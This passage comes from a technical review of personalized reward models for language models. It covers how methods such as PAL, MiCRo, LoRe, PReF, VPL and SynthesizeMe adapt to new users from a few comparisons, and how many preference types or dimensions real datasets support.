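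Both projects also train a single compromise chatbot for everyone, which requires nothing from a newcomer. Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the reward of the worst-off type, while Chidambaram and colleagues minimize the largest loss any type suffers compared with having its own chatbot. These compromises may protect minorities better than an ordinary shared model, but they don't adapt to the individual.

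### People who fall between types

A mixture model allows for uncertainty about a person's type, but it still assumes that the person belongs to exactly one. If someone picks the longer response half the time, then after 100 evenly split comparisons, the model from the length example would be 99.7% sure that this person is type B and would predict that they pick the longer response 40% of the time. More data won't correct the error, because no type in the model matches this person.

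People can also agree on which response is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026), which studies systems that learn what to recommend from users' reactions, points out that types with fixed reward functions handle this badly. If every strength of preference needs its own type, there are too many types to manage. It proposes that members of a type share only a ranking of the options. The problem matters less for pairwise accuracy, which doesn't measure strength of preference.

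Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, let users fall between types. Their model learns K prototypes and describes each user as a weighted mix of them, with weights that can't be negative and that add up to 1. In one version, the prototypes are points, and the user's ideal point is

a(u) = w_1(u) p_1 + … + w_K(u) p_K,

where p_k is a prototype and w_k(u) is the user's weight on it. A neural network maps the responses and the ideal point into a shared space, and the model predicts that the user will prefer whichever response is closer to their ideal.

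Chen and colleagues recommend the other version as the default. In it, each prototype is a function that scores responses to a given prompt, and a user's score is the weighted average of the prototype scores. If types A and B from the length example were the prototypes, a user with about a third of their weight on A and two-thirds on B would score long and short responses equally. The model would therefore correctly predict an even split for the person whose preferences the mixture model mispredicted.

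The prototypes, the neural network and the training users' weights are learned together. For a newcomer, the prototypes and network stay fixed, and only K weights, one per prototype, are estimated from the adaptation examples. If there are no examples, the model can use the training users' average weights. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the prediction error for newcomers in a simplified version of the model. The part of the bound due to estimating the weights is proportional to √(K/m), where m is the number of comparisons the newcomer supplies, so doubling the number of prototypes requires twice as many comparisons to keep that part the same. On a variant of Reddit TL;DR, ten comparisons were enough to bring newcomers to within about a point of known users' accuracy, but summary length determined every choice in that dataset.

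Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't represent people whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes. If a newcomer's preference for brevity is stronger than any prototype's, the model will put all their weight on the prototype that most favors brevity, and it may still rank most pairs correctly. But if someone cares mainly about humor and none of the prototypes reflect humor, no set of weights will capture that preference. The model will then fit the weights to whatever else differed between the responses in the newcomer's few examples. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this to future work.

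### Letting the weights depend on the prompt

The same person may want rigor in a medical answer and playfulness in a story. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, replace the fixed shares in the mixture formula with weights that depend on the prompt:

P(y preferred to y′) = Σ_k π_k(x) σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′)).

A small neural network called a router sets the weights based on the prompt. In the first stage of training, the router and the reward functions learn from ordinary comparisons without user IDs. This makes far more data usable, but the data don't show which choices came from the same person. If two groups want opposite things from the same prompt, their choices may cancel out.

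The second stage adds written context, such as a statement that the user wants a scientifically rigorous answer. Shen and colleagues use about 50 labeled comparisons for each attribute, such as clarity or humor. For each comparison, they multiply the weight on each reward function by exp(−penalty/τ) and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The penalty is the logarithmic penalty used to train reward models, and τ controls how fast the weights change. When τ is 1, this calculation is the same as the type update in the length example. The router then learns to produce the updated weights from the prompt and written context alone.

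A newcomer to MiCRo describes what they want instead of comparing responses. This is convenient for people who can describe their tastes, but Shen and colleagues note that users often leave their intentions implicit in practice, and that their own tests rely on explicit and partly synthetic descriptions. Their test on unseen users applies a model trained on one dataset to another in which the "users" are criteria such as clarity and humor, rather than new people.

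The router can also assign poor weights. On the creativity criterion, MiCRo was 63% accurate, compared with 68% for a single shared reward function. When Shen and colleagues set the weights from 16 labeled comparisons per criterion instead of from written context, average accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on that dataset but barely changed on their other one. A few labeled comparisons can therefore be more informative than written context, at least for artificial users with one clear criterion.

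### Borrowing judgments from similar users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes to find people whose judgments can supplement the newcomer's own. Its reward model is a language model that reads some of a user's past choices and any stated preferences. It then describes what the user probably wants in response to the current prompt, writes scoring criteria and scores the responses.

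The researchers build the prototypes by converting these descriptions into embeddings and grouping them with K-means. They then adjust each prototype to help separate the responses its members chose from those they rejected. They settled on 50 prototypes. Because the descriptions depend on the prompt, one person can belong to different prototypes for different prompts.

A newcomer supplies a few past choices. P-GenRM writes a description, finds the nearest prototype and selects the most similar users within it. It scores each response several times using the newcomer's own history, and once for each similar user using that person's history. The final score is

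average score from the newcomer's own history + average score from similar users' histories.

The two averages count equally, even if the similar users aren't very similar to the newcomer. Also, if the model wrongly estimates the newcomer's preferences from their few choices, it will select users who match that wrong estimate, and their scores will tend to reinforce the error.

The borrowed judgments were a weak substitute for the user's own. On the filtered PRISM data, P-GenRM was 65.3% accurate when it scored each response once from the user's own history, but 57.7% accurate when it used only eight similar users. Combining 16 scorings from the user's own history with eight from similar users gave the best result, 68.1%. Raising the number of similar users to 16 lowered accuracy to 64.6%, below the result without any borrowing.

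Much of the improvement came from scoring the same responses repeatedly, which averages out randomness in the language model's output. Sixteen scorings based on the user's own history gave 66.7%, and replacing half of them with scorings based on similar users gave 67.4%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the benefit of using similar users could easily be zero.

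## How do models with personal weights, embeddings or profiles handle a newcomer?

Many personalized reward models describe each user by a set of personal weights, an embedding or a written profile instead of assigning the user to a type. These descriptions can vary continuously, so they can suit people who fall between types. But the model then has more to estimate from a newcomer's few choices, and it can easily treat a chance pattern in them as a real preference. Much of the design of these models is meant to prevent this error.

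### Shared dimensions and personal weights

In 2025, three research groups separately proposed the same basic design. Bose and colleagues call it LoRe, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call it PReF, and Barreto and colleagues call it the reward-feature model. User u's score for a response is

r(x, y, u) = w(u) · φ(x, y) = w_1(u) φ_1(x, y) + … + w_K(u) φ_K(x, y).

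The functions φ_1 to φ_K are reward dimensions, which score responses the same way for everyone, and w_1(u) to w_K(u) are the user's weights on them. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL's default version, which averages the scores of its prototypes, is a special case of this design.

Suppose there are two reward dimensions, detail and warmth. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while response B scores 0 and 2. Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so she scores A at 1.6 and B at 0.4. The gap of 1.2 means she picks A 77% of the time. Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so he scores A at 0.6 and B at 1.4, and picks A only 31% of the time. The two users rank the responses in opposite orders even though the model's detail and warmth scores are the same for both users.

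Training learns the dimensions and the training users' weights together. For a newcomer, as in PAL, only the K weights are left to learn. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses along each dimension. The problem is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

Training has no such guarantee, because the weights and the dimensions are both unknown and are multiplied together. Shenfeld and colleagues found that when training began from random values, results varied a lot between runs, especially for new users. To avoid a random start, they arrange the choices in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and use singular value decomposition to extract the main patterns as a starting point. This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants never did, so the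 researchers had language models play users and supply the missing judgments, about 50 per prompt.

The dimensions also have to come from data that distinguishes between users. Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of a shared reward model to each simulated newcomer's ten examples. The refitted models did no better than the original, while the reward-feature model clearly improved on it. They conclude that features learned without user IDs miss how people differ. That may be right, but the last layer of a language model has far more weights than ten examples can determine, so the refitting could have failed even with good features.

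### Opposite tastes

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, while PReF and the reward-feature model allow negative weights. The difference matters most when there is only one dimension, because LoRe must then give every user a weight of 1, and so the same scores. If that dimension is length, a model with signed weights can give +1 to a user who prefers long responses and −1 to a user who prefers short ones, but LoRe can't represent both.

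A second dimension lets LoRe represent opposed tastes if it is the first with its sign reversed. If the two dimensions are v and −v, a user's score is (w_1 − w_2)v, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give Ana 0.8v, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give Ben −0.6v. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on simulated users with opposed tastes. LoRe's accuracy rose from 51% with one dimension to 89% with two, matching what their signed model achieved with one.

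A model restricted to non-negative weights generally needs one more dimension to cover the same directions as a model with signed weights. For example, non-negative mixes of three directions spread evenly around a circle can point anywhere that two signed dimensions can. The number of dimensions in a LoRe model is therefore not directly comparable with the number in a signed model.

The restriction also has a benefit, which is that it stops LoRe's weights from rising above 1. Suppose a newcomer picks the longer response in all three of their comparisons. With signed weights and no limit or penalty on their size, a larger weight on length always makes those three choices more probable, so logistic regression pushes the weight toward infinity.

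### Staying close to the average

With three comparisons and eight dimensions, there is nearly always some set of signed weights that fits every choice perfectly. Such a fit is a poor guide to the fourth choice. The usual remedy in statistics is shrinkage, which pulls an individual's estimate toward the population average, and pulls harder when there is less data:

estimate = ω × (estimate from the user's own choices) + (1 − ω) × (population average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

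Here τ² is the variance of the true weights across people, and V is the variance of the user's own estimate that comes from having a limited number of choices. If people differ a lot, ω is closer to 1 and the user's choices count for more. If the user has made few choices, V is large and the estimate stays close to the average.

In an example with one dimension, length, the average weight is 0.5 and τ² is 1/3. The two responses in each pair differ by one unit of length, and a newcomer picks the longer one a quarter of the time. A weight fitted only to the newcomer's own choices is −1.1, whether they have made 4 choices or 64.

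| Comparisons | Longer response picked | ω | Weight after shrinkage | Predicted chance of picking the longer response next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 54% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 43% |
| 64 | 16 | 0.8 | −0.78 | 31% |

The model gives a newcomer with no comparisons the population's weight. After four comparisons, it still predicts that they will prefer the longer response, because one pick out of four is weak evidence that they differ from the population.

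*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses the training users to estimate τ², the variance that comes from real differences between users. It takes the total variance of their individual estimates and subtracts the average noise variance. If nothing is left, τ² is zero and everyone gets the shared values.

Raj applied the formula to how PRISM's participants use the rating scale, since some rate everything high and others spread their ratings out. For each participant, Raj fitted a line that converts a shared model's scores into that person's ratings. The typical error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points out of 100 with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines and 23.3 after shrinkage. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because an upward-sloping line doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. This is good evidence for shrinkage, but it concerns people's rating habits rather than their taste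 in responses.

Models with personal weights usually get a similar effect by adding a penalty to the logistic regression, and a newcomer's starting point depends on what that penalty pulls the weights toward. Eldagla and colleagues penalize a user's deviation from the population's weights, so a newcomer without data gets the shared model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) also splits the weights into the population's weights and a user's deviation, to predict people's taste in generated images. Shenfeld and colleagues penalize the size of the weights, which pulls them toward zero. For a newcomer without data, all responses then score the same and the model can't rank them. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) starts from equal weights on every dimension, which is a usable default but may not match most users' preferences. LoRe's fitting rule has no penalty, so without examples every permitted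 set of weights fits equally well and the developer has to pick a default.

Shrinkage doesn't always improve accuracy. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted each newcomer's weights on five comparisons, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the population's weights, so the penalty was too weak for so little data.

### Learning where to start

Cai and colleagues also give every newcomer the same starting weights, but they choose those weights for how well they adapt. Their method, meta reward modeling, treats each training user as a rehearsal for a future newcomer. An inner loop starts from the shared weights w_0 and takes one small step to fit some of the user's comparisons:

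w(u) = w_0 − α × (slope of the penalty at w_0),

where α sets the size of the step. In the length example, suppose w_0 is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the newcomer picks the shorter response once. The slope is 0.62, the probability that the model gave to the longer response, so the weight falls to 0.19.

An outer loop then tests the adapted weights on the user's other comparisons. It adjusts w_0 and the reward dimensions so that the same step would have produced better predictions. Cai and colleagues use 10% of each training user's comparisons for the inner loop and 90% for the outer loop. For a newcomer, only the inner loop runs, starting from the final w_0.

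Taking only one step has much the same effect as shrinkage because it keeps the weights close to w_0. In an ablation on PRISM, fitting each user's weights without the meta-learning procedure lowered accuracy on unseen users by 1.8 points, more than removing any other component did.

It isn't clear how much the weights move in practice. Cai and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If the optimizer is reset for each newcomer, one step moves each weight by only about 0.001. That would rarely change which response scores higher unless the dimensions' scores are very large.

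The outer loop also gives more weight to users the adapted model still predicts badly. It multiplies each user's penalty L by σ((L − t)/γ), where t is the median penalty in the batch and γ is 0.5. A user whose penalty is 0.5 above the median gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose penalty is 0.5 below gets 0.27. This should help people with unusual tastes. But the multiplier depends only on the penalty, so it also favors people who are hard to predict because they answer inconsistently.

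### Reading choices instead of fitting weights

A model can also learn during training how to interpret a set of choices, so that no fitting is necessary when a newcomer arrives. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. The first, an encoder, takes several of a user's past comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over an embedding z. The second is a reward model that takes a response along with a value of z drawn from this distribution. The networks learn by maximizing

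average log probability of the user's choices given z − KL(distribution from the encoder ‖ prior).

The prior is the same fixed distribution for every user, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The second term therefore penalizes the encoder for treating a user as distinctive, unless doing so improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This is another way of pulling users toward a common default.

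Variational preference learning (VPL) has to work with whichever choices a newcomer supplies. On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to show the model each training comparison several times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other choices.

An encoder's estimate of a newcomer's preferences can stop improving after a few answers. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's embeddings hardly changed with more examples. In a test on simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL matched PReF after 5 answers, but its results were the same after 20 answers as after 10, while PReF's continued to improve. Logistic regression can keep refining a newcomer's weights, whereas VPL's encoder is fixed after training. When data is sparse, the KL term may also push the encoder to output almost the same distribution for everyone, a failure known as posterior collapse,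 and the reward model then behaves like a shared one.

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) use no user embedding in *Group Preference Optimization*. They train a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict new preferences directly from past ones. Each input item combines the embedding of a prompt and response with the response's score, which is left blank when the model has to predict it. They removed the usual position information, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the predictions.

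In each round of training, Zhao and colleagues pick a group at random, reveal a random number of its preferences and have the transformer predict the rest. The transformer therefore practices with both small and large numbers of examples, but never with none, so a newcomer who hasn't made any choices would need a separate default. Zhao and colleagues designed the method mainly for the survey answers of demographic groups and countries, but Ryan and colleagues and Cai and colleagues have since applied it to individual users.

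### Carrying the uncertainty along

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) combine an encoder with weighted reward dimensions. They object that LoRe and PReF give each user one exact set of weights, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

The encoder converts each past choice into a bell curve. The curve's center is the taste the choice suggests, and its variance is larger when the evidence is weaker. The model combines the curves by averaging their centers, each weighted by 1/variance. Suppose one choice suggests +1.0 with a variance of 0.25, and another suggests −0.5 with a variance of 1. The first gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined center is (4 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.7, compared with a simple average of 0.25. The combined variance is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2.

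Each user and each reward dimension has a bell curve in the same space. The closer a dimension's curve is to the user's, the more weight that dimension gets for that user. This takes a single pass through the network, without any fitting to the newcomer.

Lee and colleagues also move the predicted probabilities closer to 50% during training when the dimensions disagree. The model computes the score gap between two responses on each dimension, then the weighted average m and weighted variance s² of those gaps. It predicts the user's choice from m / √(1 + πs²/8) instead of m. If two equally weighted dimensions give gaps of +3 and −1, m is 1 and s² is 4. The adjusted gap is 0.62, so the predicted probability falls from 73% to 65%. The adjustment never changes which response gets the higher predicted probability, so it affects accuracy only through what the model learns in training.

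The method's name is slightly misleading about how it measures uncertainty. The combined variance falls with every choice, even when choices conflict. Conflicting choices instead increase s² by putting the user's center between the dimensions, which spreads out the weights. But the center also falls between the dimensions for someone whose taste really is a mixture of two of them, so the model keeps treating this person as uncertain even after hundreds of consistent choices.

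### Writing a profile

Ryan and colleagues represent the user in words. A choice between two responses doesn't reveal the reason for it, which could be the content, the tone or the length. Their method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model propose reasons and then checks them against the user's other choices:

1. The language model sees some of the user's past comparisons without the answers. It reasons about which response the user might prefer, and why, and then makes a prediction. The method discards the reasoning behind wrong predictions.
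2. It repeats this ten times on different random subsets, and keeps the set of reasons that best helps the model predict choices it has held back.
3. The language model turns the surviving reasons into a written description of the user, called a persona.
4. With the persona as context, the method repeats the first two steps to find the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new responses, or into the input of a trained reward model. Users can read their own persona, and one model can use a persona that another model wrote. A newcomer who has made no choices yet gets no persona, so the language model judges responses as it would for anyone.

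The weak point is the check on held-back choices, because a persona that is wrong about the user can pass it by chance. Users typically have between 5 and 15 comparisons in all, so there may be only a handful to check against. If there are five, and the persona's reasons are worthless so the model is guessing, a single attempt would still get at least four right 19% of the time, and the best of ten attempts would do so 87% of the time.

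The examples may matter more than the persona. With the largest language model that Ryan and colleagues tried, adding only the selected examples raised accuracy by 5 points on their Chatbot Arena data and 3 points on PRISM. Adding only the persona slightly lowered accuracy on both.

Written profiles are also limited to tastes that a language model can notice and describe. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked simple properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. They gave ten of a user's choices to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predicted new choices no better than guessing. Both models are now old, and such tastes may be unusually hard to infer from reading.

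### Choosing what to ask

Newcomers' examples are more useful if the system can choose which comparisons to show them. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair for which the newcomer's predicted preference is most uncertain. Let Δ be the list of differences between the two responses on the reward dimensions. The uncertainty is proportional to

√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ),

where H is a matrix that records how much the newcomer's earlier answers have revealed about each dimension. Every answered comparison adds p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ to H, where p is the predicted probability of the choice. Close calls therefore add the most. The penalty on the weights adds a constant β to each dimension from the start.

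Suppose β is 1 and a newcomer has answered 12 close comparisons that differed by one unit in length but not in warmth. H is then 12 × 0.25 + 1 = 4 for length and still 1 for warmth. Another one-unit comparison would have an uncertainty of √(1/4) = 0.5 on length and 1 on warmth, so the next question is about warmth. The system can have a chatbot write two responses that differ in the desired direction, so it doesn't have to find a suitable pair in a dataset. With simulated judgments, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

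The rule starts by treating every dimension as equally unknown, so it can waste a question on something nearly everyone agrees about. Poddar and colleagues select the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the newcomer's embedding z. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed. Neither approach helps if the system can only observe the choices people make in ordinary use.

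### More raters or more comparisons

Like PAL with its prototypes, all these methods depend on what the training users have in common with the newcomer. Barreto and colleagues prove a result about how many training users, or raters, are necessary. Suppose m raters judge n comparisons each. Let L_S be a model's average penalty on this data and L_D its average penalty over the whole population, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

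|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the variance of the penalty across one user's comparisons, averaged over users. B is the variance between users' average penalties, and is large when the model suits some people much better than others. More comparisons per rater reduce W/n but not B, so only adding raters reduces the error that comes from B.

The table shows the bound for W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

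| Raters | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Largest likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

With the same 1,000 comparisons, using ten times as many raters more than halves the bound. Even unlimited comparisons from 100 raters can't match one comparison from each of 1,000. With a fixed number of raters, m, some error remains however many comparisons, n, each rater makes. The upper bound alone doesn't show this, but the variance of L_S is (W/n + B)/m, which can't fall below B/m.

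For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. But a personalized model needs several comparisons from each training user to learn how to adapt, some to adapt to and at least one to test the result. Chidambaram and colleagues' proof that one two-way choice per person can't reveal preference types is another reason to collect more than one. Reddit TL;DR is close to the opposite extreme, with only 20 labelers in the training half of the usual split. Collecting thousands more comparisons from each of them would do little to show how well a model works for anyone else.

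## How many preference types or dimensions do the data support?

A second reward dimension slightly improves accuracy in predicting real people's choices, and further dimensions hardly help. The evidence on preference types is weaker, because an experiment that compared two types with one was too imprecise to show which was better. Larger numbers in this literature, such as 21 or 50, are not counts of types of people.

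### Types, dimensions and reasons

Researchers count three different things: preference types (groups of people), reward dimensions (scoring functions), and reasons for choosing a response, such as its clarity.

A few dimensions can produce many types. Suppose people differ only in whether they prefer long or short, warm or blunt, and funny or serious responses. Three reward dimensions (length, warmth and humor) can describe all eight types of user if each weight is +1 or −1. The table shows how each type scores a long, warm and serious response, which has values of +1, +1 and −1 on the three dimensions.

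| Type of user | Weights on length, warmth, humor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Long, warm, funny | +1, +1, +1 | 1 |
| Long, warm, serious | +1, +1, −1 | 3 |
| Long, blunt, funny | +1, −1, +1 | −1 |
| Long, blunt, serious | +1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Short, warm, funny | −1, +1, +1 | −1 |
| Short, warm, serious | −1, +1, −1 | 1 |
| Short, blunt, funny | −1, −1, +1 | −3 |
| Short, blunt, serious | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

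A model based on types needs eight reward functions for this population and, if the types are equally common, learns each one from an eighth of the users, while a model based on dimensions learns three functions from everyone. With ten such traits, there would be 1,024 types but only ten dimensions. Types can also outnumber dimensions when a researcher divides a single dimension into several types, such as eight levels of how much people like long responses.

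The number of reasons doesn't determine either of the other counts. If everyone weighs accuracy and clarity the same way, people have two reasons for their choices, but there is only one type and a shared model suits them all. One person can also have different reasons on different occasions, choosing a programming answer for its clarity and a poem for its humor.

### Choosing the number

Fit to the training data can't show how many preference types or dimensions the data support, because adding more never worsens the best possible fit. For example, a three-type model can match a two-type model by giving the third type a share of zero. It usually fits better, because the extra type can fit chance patterns.

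Suppose users don't care about length, and each flips a coin five times to choose between a long and a short response. A researcher puts everyone who picked the longer response at least three times into one type, and everyone else into another. These two types predict 69% of the choices used to form them, but only 50% of the same people's next choices.

Researchers usually choose the number of types or dimensions by fitting models with different numbers and comparing them on held-out choices. They can compare accuracy or likelihood, which is the probability a model gave to the choices people made. Likelihood is more sensitive because it also increases when a model gives a higher probability to a choice it already predicted correctly. The final accuracy figure should come from a third set of choices, because the best of several noisy scores is probably inflated by chance.

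Chen and colleagues simulated 100 users drawn from three known groups and fitted PAL with one, two and three prototypes. Held-out accuracy rose from 72% to 84% to 91%. In another simulation, they gave each user one of several interests, such as art or math, and accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the number of interests.

Real data rarely give such a clear answer, partly because the best number of types or dimensions depends on how much data there is. Each one added means more to estimate from a new user's few comparisons, so it can lower accuracy even when it captures a real difference between people. If accuracy stops rising after two dimensions, people may not differ in other ways, or there may be too little data to learn those differences.

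### Dimensions and prototypes on real choices

Cai and colleagues widely varied the number of base functions, their name for reward dimensions. Going from one to two improved accuracy slightly. Adding more made no noticeable difference, so they settled on two.

A model with one reward function predicts much like a shared model unless some users' weights are negative. The slight improvement from adding a second function is therefore roughly the whole benefit of personal weights.

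In a related test, Cai and colleagues replaced the weighted functions with one neural network and adapted the whole network to each user. Accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.8%. The single network could still change its rankings for each user, so this is only a rough test of one function against two.

People's preferences may vary along more than the two dimensions that are enough for this data. The PRISM users had an average of six conversations each, and Cai and colleagues kept half of each user's data for testing. Their method also moves a new user's weights only one small step from the shared starting point, which limits how much a third dimension can help. But more data per person may not change the result. On Community Alignment, whose annotators typically made more choices, accuracy is flat from one to 20 dimensions.

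Shenfeld and colleagues found about six dimensions useful. When they gave PReF 40 comparisons from each new user on PRISM prompts, its predictions improved with up to six dimensions but little beyond that. In the singular value decomposition they used to start training, the strength of the extracted patterns also leveled off at about six. They suggest looking for this "elbow" instead of fitting a model for every candidate number. However, language models had supplied the missing judgments, so six may be the number of ways those models varied their answers, which could be more or fewer than the ways people differ.

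Chen and colleagues do not report comparing different numbers of prototypes on real preferences. For Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images, they used one prototype because they thought strict rating rules may have hidden the raters' differences. Their model, PAL, was 70.0% accurate on this dataset, versus 68.0% for an earlier reward model called PickScore. With one prototype, everyone gets the same scores, so personalization can't explain that gain.

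PAL's accuracy rose from 60% with one prototype to 93% with two on the version of Reddit TL;DR in which each labeler either always prefers longer summaries or always prefers shorter ones. Like the simulations, this result only confirms that PAL can find two groups when there are exactly two.

### Fifty prototypes

The 50 prototypes in P-GenRM are clusters of descriptions written for particular prompts. One person can belong to several clusters, so the number of prototypes is not evidence for many types of people. For one PRISM user, the description for a prompt about music stressed concrete recommendations, while the description for a prompt about moral responsibility stressed openness to several viewpoints.

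Zhang and colleagues, who developed P-GenRM, chose 50 prototypes by measuring how much of the variation among the descriptions' embeddings a limited number of singular vectors could capture. This variation includes differences between prompts as well as between people. They then tested other numbers of prototypes. In the table, every row with prototypes combines eight scorings based on the user's own history with four based on similar users.

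| Prototypes | Chatbot Arena accuracy | PRISM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, one scoring | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| None, eight scorings | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 25 | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 73.7% | 67.3% |
| 125 | 73.5% | 67.2% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the prototypes with the first row, so the gain they report includes the benefit of scoring each response several times. Compared with the second row, which is a fairer baseline, 50 prototypes raise accuracy by 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.7 on PRISM, while 25 prototypes slightly lower it on Chatbot Arena. The standard errors, about 1.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM, are too large to reliably distinguish 25 prototypes from 50 or 125.

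More prototypes also narrow P-GenRM's search for similar users. The best number for that search could be 50 even if people's tastes varied continuously and didn't form groups.

### Two groups of labelers

Shashidhar and colleagues tested for types of people more directly by splitting 21 Reddit TL;DR labelers into two groups. The group models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, against 52.1% for the single model. Whether a test can detect differences this small depends on the number of test comparisons, n. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 50/√n percentage points.

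Shashidhar and colleagues don't report how many test comparisons came from these 21 labelers. They held out 30% of 150,000 comparisons from 40 labelers for testing, so if the 21 contributed a proportional share, they supplied roughly 24,000 test comparisons, or 12,000 per group. The standard error would then be about 0.5 points for each group's model and 0.3 for the single model. The larger difference, 1.1 points, would be about two standard errors, and the smaller one, 0.6 points, about one. These standard errors don't include chance variation between training runs, which could easily be as large.

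The design has a flaw that a bigger test wouldn't fix. The single model's 52.1% covers all the labelers, while each group model's score presumably covers only its own group. If one group is easier to predict, its model will score higher even if splitting the labelers achieved nothing. For example, the single model might score 53.2% on the first group and 51.0% on the second, in which case the first group gained nothing from having its own model. A fair test would score both models on the same comparisons. It would also repeat the experiment with randomly divided labelers to check whether the clusters do better than arbitrary groups.

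These clusters also show little sign of being stable. The researchers described each labeler with 8 numbers in one run and 16 in another, and none of the pairs they singled out as especially similar or opposed in the first run reappeared in the second.

Cai and colleagues' shared model is about 68% accurate on Reddit TL;DR, so models that barely beat guessing are unlikely to reveal much about how people's preferences differ. The experiment therefore neither supports two types over one nor rules out two types.

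### Twenty-one reasons

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but they measured something narrower than that phrase suggests.

They began with 18,319 Chatbot Arena comparisons, all from English conversations with a single question and a clear winner. They showed GPT-4o each conversation and the user's choice, and asked for the most likely reasons. The users had not given any. This produced 4,469 different labels, which GPT-4o merged into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. The 89% is the share of the 4,469 labels that belong to those 21 categories, and it doesn't take into account who made each choice.

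The most common categories were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). Most people want all three. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena included many weak models alongside strong ones, so these categories often explain why one answer was better for any user.

To check the labels, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 comparisons with the original user's choice. Raters had to infer the reason for each choice and could tick any of six options: the reason GPT-4o had generated for that comparison, four reasons from other comparisons, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real preferences.

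That conclusion is too strong. The raters were guessing at a stranger's motives, with a plausible explanation already in front of them. Their answers are good evidence that GPT-4o's explanations are believable, but a believable explanation may be wrong. For example, a user who chose a response because it agreed with their politics could appear to have chosen it for its clarity.

Even a perfect list of 21 reasons would not determine the number of preference types. If everyone weighed the reasons equally, there would be one type. If each person cared about just one reason, there would be up to 21. If people could care or not care about each reason independently, there could be 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. The number of dimensions might be lower than 21, since preferences for concise and thorough answers could be opposite ends of one dimension. The 1% cutoff also removes rare reasons, which may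 be the ones that distinguish a minority from everyone else.

Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that future work could describe each user as a weighted combination of these preferences. Fitting the weights to individuals and testing them on new choices would show how many of the 21 categories help predict differences between people.

### Reproducing a population's disagreements

A small set of reward functions may reproduce how a population's preferences split, even if nobody knows which function suits which person. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a set of functions pairwise calibrated if it matches the population's split on every pair of responses. If 70% of people prefer the first response, functions with 70% of the total weight must score it higher. The calibration error, ε, is the average squared difference between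 the share of people and the share of weight.

They prove that the number of functions needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, however large the population is. The reason is much the same as for opinion polls. Suppose a researcher picks k people at random and uses their reward functions. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the expected squared error is therefore at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. With 100 functions, it is at most 5 points.

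Because researchers can't observe people's full reward functions in practice, Halpern and colleagues built sets of eight reward models, training each new model on the errors left by the earlier ones. They used three human datasets (Reddit TL;DR, MultiPref and HelpSteer2) and the simulated users of PersonalLLM. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single deterministic reward function could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models.

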